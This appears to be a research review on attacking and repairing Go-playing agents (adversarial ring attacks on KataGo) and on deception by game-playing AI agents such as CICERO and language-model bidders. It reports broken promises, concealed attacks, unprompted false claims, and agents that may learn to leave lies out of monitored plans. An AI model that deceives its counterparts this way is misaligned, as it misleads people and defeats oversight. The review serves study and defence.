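#### Attackers from outside the series

Adversary 9 had trained on the earlier networks in the series, which an outside attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a separate adversary against the final network alone, starting from the early checkpoint that had no ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Training it took 5% as much computation as training the network.

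*Iterated adversarial training*, a third page on the researchers' website, explains that this adversary gets the network to build *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap of two empty points between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one of the points, the player can connect through the other. The adversary lets the network link a large ring with these joints, then threatens to cut one. The network protects the joint when it should capture some of the adversary's loose stones, and the adversary then captures the whole ring.

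Another adversary, the one that began by passing, won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits and 5% when it used 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits in these tests, but their wins did not depend entirely on searching more than the network's 512 visits. The passing adversary did just as well with 64 visits, and both won some games without search.

Adversary 9 shows that the final network wasn't safe at 4,096 visits, although these two results make it look fairly safe. How an adversary trains evidently affects which attacks it finds. Developers also can't treat an adversary's flat training curve as evidence of safety, because the original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search.

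#### The cost of each side

Over nine rounds, defence took 282 processor-days and attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. One round of defence took as few as eight processor-days. Defending against a known adversary is therefore easier than attacking, but the developer has to do both, since each round of defence needs a new attack to train on.

To save compute, Tseng and colleagues cut several later rounds of attack short, and they weren't sure that training against the resulting weaker adversaries helped the network much. Nine rounds with stronger adversaries might have produced a better defence.

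### Replacing the network

*Vision transformer*, also from the researchers' website, points out that the Go programs known to have the ring weakness all use *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board.

In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested a partial explanation for the weakness. A network could judge most groups by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This simple method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a more accurate one. He was more than 70% confident that the weakness came from some combination of convolutional networks and a shortage of ring positions in the training data.

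To test the first half of this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *transformer*, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. It learned only from self-play. At 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. A fine-tuned ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which plays like a novice and had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

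The researchers also built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too. Because the board is small, distance is a less likely explanation for the error.

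This experiment is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause, but it can't rule out that some other network design would avoid the weakness. The transformer had only 16 layers and far less training than KataGo. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary took more than four times as much computation to train as the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's network, which combined convolution with a transformer. It was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

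Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, which fits the developer's point about scarce data. The weakness also appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of going away as the program got stronger.

KataGo's developers have since adopted transformers. They announced on 29 July 2026 that version 1.17.0 was the first official release to support them, and that the new networks were stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's previous ones. They planned to use the transformers for self-play once enough of the volunteers who contribute computing time had upgraded. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks. The new networks are stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat, but greater strength didn't protect earlier versions of KataGo, so the change shouldn't count as a repair until someone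 has tried to attack them.

### How much the repairs achieved

The repairs made some attacks harder. The first ring adversary won 72% of games against KataGo's original network, even when KataGo used 10 million visits. Later adversaries all won a smaller share against the repaired networks, even though KataGo used only 65,536 visits. A summary of *Beyond the Board* from FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked, describes the defences as incomplete, which seems fair.

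The improvement is doubtful at lower search settings. The bamboo-joint adversary needed about 500 processor-days of training to win over 60% of games against the network from the nine rounds at 256 visits. That was faster than the original adversary learned to exploit the original network. Anyone who runs the agent with little search, perhaps to get quick moves, may therefore get little protection.

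The poor generalisation may be due to the variety of ring positions. In the same comment about the gift attack, KataGo's developer lists many ways in which they can differ. The ring can be large or small, it may or may not contain a safe internal space, the group inside it may be alive or dead, and each group can have a different number of empty points around it. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each adversary tends to settle on one or two of these, so nine adversaries could miss most of them.

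Ordinary Go has at least as much variety, but self-play covers it far better. Developers could add far more ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But it is hard to find enough different attacks, since the collection has to cover cases that nobody has yet discovered.

More attack positions also leave fewer games for everything else. Tseng and colleagues cared most about robustness and accepted some loss of strength. At 4,096 visits, their final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the one they started with. The original won 66% of direct games between the two, close to the 65% predicted by that gap. The repaired network was still far stronger than any human, but KataGo's developer also has to consider people who use the program to analyse ordinary games. For them, losing strength in every game to prevent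 a very rare kind of loss might not be worthwhile. This may be why he used such a small share of attack positions.

Finding attacks with less computation would help with both problems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent does badly, with no need to train an adversary. It uses *quality-diversity* search, which tries to collect many different solutions instead of a single best one. An adversary that stops at its first success doesn't provide this variety. It is an open question whether such a search could find positions as elaborate as the ones that beat KataGo.

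Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods such as PSRO and DeepNash, which might find and remove ring attacks during training. They also propose to keep updating the agent after release, so that it can respond while an attacker is still learning.

### When a repair is good enough

Developers cannot show that an agent has no weaknesses left, so it helps to decide in advance what a repair should achieve. Tseng and colleagues propose some standards for this.

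One test is whether a person of ordinary skill could have avoided the agent's losing mistakes. The person takes over for a few moves without knowing what happens next. Someone who knows how the game went chooses which moves. If the person can reliably save games that the agent would have lost, the agent fails. All the repaired Go programs failed, because an amateur can nearly always defend against these ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

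Another standard is the amount of computation it takes to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this amount, because someone may find a method that needs less. The amount can also fall suddenly when an attacker reuses an earlier adversary, as happened with the larger ring.

The last standard is how much extra search it takes to fix the problem. For comparison, the researchers played each repaired program against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. Each program needed more search to beat its strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, even though the adversaries were far worse at ordinary Go. A developer can use the same comparison to decide whether raising the number of visits is a reasonable defence.

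### A repair checklist

1. Reproduce the weakness. The developer should save the agent's exact version, its settings and the positions where it went wrong, then replay them with the settings that users will have. Settings can matter a great deal: the adversary trained against the transformer won about 14 percentage points more often in training than in evaluation, until the researchers made the settings more alike. Changing one detail at a time helps to identify the cause, as when KataGo's developer changed the superko rule or the researchers moved a single stone to break a ring.

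2. Repair a copy of the agent and keep the old version. If the cause is a bug or a faulty reward, the developer should correct that before adding any training data. When fine-tuning an agent that has already trained for a long time, it is safer to make small updates. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's default update size made the network much weaker at first, so they cut it to a tenth. Most of the training games should still be ordinary ones.

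3. Test old skills and old attacks. The repaired agent should play the unrepaired one, along with the usual held-out opponents. A loss of 107 Elo points lowers the expected score by 15 percentage points, or three standard errors after 100 games. A loss of 10 points lowers it by only about 1.4 percentage points, and takes nearly 5,000 games to detect with two standard errors. Every earlier attack should stay in the test set too, since a new repair may undo an older one. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for robot defences, calling for tests against past attacks and a way to undo changes that conflict.

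4. Train a fresh adversary against the repaired agent. At least one run should start from the adversary that found the weakness, because a small variation may be enough to beat the repair. Another should start from a random network or an early checkpoint, as the gift adversary did. The developer should test both against several amounts of search and budget far more computation for them than for the repair itself. If a fresh adversary wins, its games can go into the next repair, but it then no longer counts as a held-out opponent.

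## Deception in games played with language

A poker player who bluffs with a Jack misleads the opponent without saying anything, and an agent that can't bluff plays worse. In negotiation games, an agent can also deceive through statements, such as promises it doesn't plan to keep. If the agent plays with people, the developer may want to forbid false promises even when they help it win.

Researchers have studied deception in games played with language most closely in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, so players need allies, but nothing forces them to keep agreements.

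Meta's agent CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. CICERO learned partly from human games, because self-play alone can produce habits that people don't share. Earlier negotiating programs trained by self-play developed language that nobody could interpret. Even in Diplomacy without messages, a self-play method that was superhuman with two players did badly in games with several people.

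### Tying messages to moves

Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 online games of Diplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages. They trained a language model to predict what a player would write next. People often lie in Diplomacy, so a model that only imitated players would learn to lie too.

To control what CICERO's language model wrote, the team gave it an *intent* with each message. An intent is the set of moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. During play, CICERO's planning software supplies the intent, and the language model writes a message to match.

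The training messages also needed intents. If each message were paired with the moves its sender later made, a case where England promised to support France and then attacked would teach the model to promise support when it planned to attack. The team therefore trained a second model to infer the intent from the conversation, using only cases where a lie detector classified players as truthful about their orders. This model would normally pair England's promise with support, whatever England did later. In a small test, its intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

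So selecting truthful data didn't require deleting every lie. The language model could still train on England's message as an example of how to offer support.

CICERO recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. It bases its messages about the current turn on the moves it intends to make, but for later turns it uses a model that imitates human play. A promise about next year is therefore less closely tied to CICERO's own planning.

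Before sending a message, CICERO runs it through several filters. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter blocks messages that contradict the intent. It caught 65% of those in its test and blocked 24% of all messages. A third filter estimates how the other players would react and blocks messages that would make CICERO's planned moves less valuable. For example, it can stop CICERO from telling a player which of their territories CICERO is about to attack, so CICERO can hide an attack without saying anything false.

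Experts judged 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the intent nor the board. If 7 in 100 CICERO messages contradict the plan and the filter catches 65% of those, about 2.5 remain among the 76 messages that pass the filter, or about 3%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests. Some of the remaining contradictory messages would also be mistakes that helped nobody.

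### The penalty for departing from human play

CICERO's planning software has to predict what people will do and then choose good moves. It assumes that each player wants to score well but also plays somewhat like a typical human:

U(π) = u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected value, and τ is a prediction of human play based on the board and the conversation. The last term, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far π departs from τ:

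KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum covers every possible move a. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π relies more on moves that people rarely make. The number λ determines how much this matters. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best choice has the same form as DeepNash's:

π(a) ∝ τ(a)e^(u(a)/λ)

Unlike DeepNash, CICERO kept the same reference, human play, throughout its self-play training.

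Suppose a player has promised to support an ally, and keeping the promise is worth 0.50 while attacking the ally is worth 0.60. People in this situation attack 10% of the time.

| λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0.003 | Over 99.9% |

As λ approaches zero, the player chooses the most valuable move, however unusual, and human play only breaks ties. A large λ doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the player will then betray allies as often as people do.

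CICERO used a larger λ to predict other players' moves than to choose its own. Its final move was the one with the highest u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ at 0.003. In this example, the attack scores about 0.593 and the promised support about 0.500, so CICERO would attack. Even if a human player who had made the same promise were 99% likely to keep it, the penalty from λ log τ(a) would prevent the attack only if attacking gained less than about 0.014. The penalty did much more to make CICERO's predictions of people realistic than to make it keep its promises.

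CICERO learned the value of different positions through self-play, but these training games had no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much compute. The language model therefore never received a reward for a lie that won a game. However, CICERO's planning did not account for how its messages might affect relationships later in the game, so it gave no weight to a reputation for keeping promises.

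### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, but acknowledge that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in their survey *AI deception*, dispute the claim of honesty and document promises that CICERO broke. These examples don't show how often it broke promises, which would require a count over many games.

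*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of CICERO in the other seats. CICERO won 20 of them. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders players submitted.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
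| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The software detected almost the same number of broken promises per player per game by CICERO (1.3) as by people (1.4). Counting per message makes CICERO look more honest than people because it sent about twice as many messages per player.

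The software also made many errors. Only 51% of the broken promises it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it could miss a player who agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed it. If it made different kinds of errors on CICERO's messages than on people's, even the comparison between CICERO and people could be wrong.

Players suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But these suspicions are poor evidence of lying, partly because the players knew that some opponents were bots. They also missed most human lies, catching only five of the 45 messages to other people that the senders themselves marked as lies. Players suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages between people, and choosing that many at random would have caught about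 three lies.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as deception.

| What a player does | False when sent? | Broken promise? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises support while planning an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises support, gets a better offer, and attacks without warning | No | Yes | Not when making the promise |
| Promises support but enters the wrong order | No | Yes | No |
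| Discusses a shared enemy to distract from a planned attack | No | No | Yes |

CICERO's design mainly prevents it from promising moves that it isn't planning to make. But it keeps recalculating its plan, so it can later drop a promise without telling anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even if the player originally meant to keep the promise, because the other player may still be relying on it.

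It is harder to say whether CICERO meant to mislead anyone. It had no component for inventing useful lies, but it withheld messages that would have revealed its attacks. A person who did this on purpose could reasonably be called deceptive. The researchers didn't tell the league's players in advance which games included an AI, although the website said it took part in AI research.

I think Meta's claim is fair if it means that CICERO's messages usually matched its plans when it sent them. It is too generous if honesty includes warning an ally when the plan changes.

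CICERO's wins at Diplomacy don't show that honesty helps an agent win, because they apparently came mostly from tactics. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other with different kinds of messages, the best kind gained only about 0.2 supply centres over the baseline, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. We therefore can't tell from CICERO's games how much an agent that depends on persuasion would lose by being honest.

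### When the role calls for deception

More recent experiments use general language models not trained for the game they play. Some of these models deceive because their instructions give them a reason to. In the video game Among Us, for example, most players are crewmates who complete tasks, while a few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games between copies of Llama 3.2 and used another language model to sort deceptive statements by type. Of these statements, 91.2% were *equivocation*, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. No type reliably predicted who would win.

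The labels may exaggerate how much deception there was. The classifier also assigned them to crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so some of the equivocation was probably just vague writing. Vague statements were more common in games where players voted out more people, perhaps because suspicion makes impostors evasive, or because those games had more meetings and so more statements of every kind. The experiment used only one model, and another might lie more directly or more successfully.

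### Deception nobody asked for

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Two models acted as bidders, and each received a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A third model played the client and chose a winner based on the bidders' public claims. A fourth model compared those claims with the private descriptions.

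When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested still made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Permission to deceive raised this only to between 90% and 98%. The agents were therefore already making false claims before they had any practice at the task. However, the instructions told them to win the contract, and a truthful bid might have had little chance in many scenarios.

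Simpler games make it easier to tell what an agent planned. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. In each of ten rounds, five agents each wrote down a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose what to play.

How often a model acted against what it had announced depended heavily on the game. With five copies of the same model playing together, Claude never did so in one game but did in 61.9% of cases in another. Llama ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already privately planned more than 90% of the breaks. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one player had to make a sacrifice for the group, it had planned only 4.5% of them, so it mostly changed course after the announcement.

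A player can break an announcement without trying to take advantage of anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, and each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke over 96% of their announcements, but GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and averaged 2 points, while Llama announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and averaged 2.99. Counting only broken announcements would make the two models look equally deceptive.

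Honest announcements don't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the same game together, they began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meals they ordered, and they kept earning 2 points each. Llama did much worse in mixed groups because it tended to trust what the others announced. A single Llama agent among four copies of Claude averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

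The set-up may have encouraged deception, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say. The private plan is also text written by the model, and may not show what determined its choice.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that human players in games played with language often broke promises to cooperate, while language-model agents set up to act fairly occasionally did so.

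### What practice adds

Ying and colleagues also tested whether experience made their bidders more deceptive. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The network's parameters stayed the same. The table gives the results for agents whose original instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Turns with deceptive claims, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
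|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64%, 78% | 6%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54%, 70% | 4%, 36% |
| Grok 4 | 36%, 48% | 10%, 40% |
| Qwen3 Max | 52%, 68% | 8%, 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40%, 60% | 4%, 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 44%, 56% | 2%, 32% |

All six models became more deceptive and won more often, but the extra deception may not explain the extra wins, because the agents may also have learned to write better bids. When GPT-5 had permission to deceive, the share of its sessions with a false claim fell from 98% to 96%, while its win rate rose from 8% to 46%.

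In another version, Ying and colleagues guided the agents to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, but it and Kimi still made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues describe this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition the measure counts deceptive claims. These agents had concentrated their false claims in fewer turns, so their wins are little evidence of whether honest bidders can succeed.

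In the repeated games, practice could make agents more or less truthful. The agents kept notes on how much they trusted each other, but their parameters didn't change. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude acted against all of its announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12% and 28%. In the game that needed a volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

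Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, trained two opposing groups of agents in a simplified New York. The 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations, while the 100 Red agents tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards. Blue agents didn't know who was Red. Both groups started from the same small language model. Over ten rounds, the researchers collected examples of good and bad behaviour from the simulation, trained each group on them, and ran the simulation again.

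The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. However, the best version had only 150 Blue agents, so the standard error is about four percentage points, and choosing the best of ten versions exaggerates the gain. In every version, at least 70.7% of Blue agents passed a billboard, and the version with the lowest share was not the one whose agents reached their destination most often.

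Blue agents nearly always rejected a bad suggestion the first time, but 84.6% of those that did eventually followed Red's advice. Of the Blue agents that met one Red agent, 56.6% passed a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that met several. The measure counts every visit, whatever caused it, so some may have passed one by chance. Agents that wandered for longer would also have met more Red agents and passed more billboards.

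This experiment is the closest of the four to self-play training, but it doesn't show that training made Red more deceptive. Sinha and colleagues had given Red that role from the start, and its influence fell slightly in the better Blue versions. They also used language models to judge how easily individual Blue agents were manipulated, but agreement between the judges was so low (0.204, where 1 is perfect agreement) that they don't base strong claims on the scores.

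| Experiment | Source of the deception | Effect of practice | Did training change the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | The impostor role | Not tested | No |
| Bidding | Already common when agents were told only to win | More deceptive turns | No |
| Repeated games | Already common in some games when agents were told to maximise their outcome | Rose or fell, depending on the game | No |
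| Simulated New York | The Red role | Red's influence fell slightly | Yes |

### Do these habits carry over to other tasks?

A developer who trains a language model on competitive games also needs to know whether it will deceive people outside those games. Ying and colleagues provide limited evidence on this from a test that reused instructions agents had developed in one bidding scenario in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with instructions developed to encourage deception, while Qwen won 67% with those developed to encourage honesty.

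Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better than honesty. But 67% of nine scenarios is six, so the difference for Qwen is only three contracts. All nine scenarios also involved bidding, with the same incentive to exaggerate, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would mislead a user who asked for help with something else. It is also unclear whether a habit learned by changing a model's parameters would transfer in the same way as one written into its instructions.

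In Shi and colleagues' results, the same model could be perfectly truthful in one game and break most of its announcements in another, so how often a model breaks its announcements in one game is a poor guide to how often it will in the next. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its promises in a negotiation either.

A better test would compare three copies of a model: one with no game training, one trained on a game that rewards deception, and one trained on a similar game where deception doesn't help. The developer would give all three the same tasks unrelated to the games, including some where a lie would be useful. If only the second copy became less truthful, the likely cause would be the rewarded deception. Without the third copy, the developer couldn't separate the effect of rewarding deception from the effects of game training in general.

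### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it can prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting truthful training data | Learning to pair a promise with a planned betrayal | Promises dropped when plans change |
| A penalty for departing from human play | Strategies and language that people don't recognise | Betrayals that people also commit, or that gain enough |
| A penalty for broken promises | Lies that the detector catches | Vague promises and undetected lies |
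| Message filters | Messages that contradict the current plan | Concealment and later changes of plan |
| Lie detection | Deception that leaves evidence in messages, plans or moves | Misleading statements that are technically true |
| Binding contracts | Breaking an agreed move | Misleading claims about anything outside the contract |

Shi and colleagues suggest penalising broken announcements but didn't test this. The penalty needed depends on how reliably a detector catches them. Suppose a false promise raises an agent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and a win is worth 1. If the detector catches 71% of broken promises, as Wongkamjan and colleagues' software did, the penalty has to be above 0.10/0.71 ≈ 0.14 for the lie to lower the agent's expected reward. But about half of that software's reports were false alarms, so the agent would also lose reward for many honest messages.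 It might learn to avoid clear promises, and vague language is already the most common form of deception in the Among Us games.

Reading an agent's private plans can catch some lies before the agent acts. This would have worked well in the games where agents had planned most of the announcements they broke, but badly for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game. Asking the agent whether it has lied is even less reliable. In the bidding experiment, agents identified all their deceptive claims after unguided revision, but Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% after revising their instructions to be more deceptive. If the developer also penalises agents for what they write in their plans, the agents may learn to leave the lie out.

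In some games, the rules can make lying about moves impossible. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that agree on joint plans through binding contracts. Software has to enforce these contracts, whereas ordinary Diplomacy allows players to break their word.

For an agent like CICERO, a developer could add software that lists the agent's current promises and checks them against its plan whenever the plan changes. If a promise conflicts with the new plan, the agent must either keep the promise or tell the other player that it no longer applies. Once the agent can no longer send messages, it must keep the promise. The agent would have to give up some surprise attacks. The developer can measure how this affects its results by comparing games played with and without the check, ideally against people who know the rule, because they may be more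 willing to cooperate with an agent whose promises they can trust.
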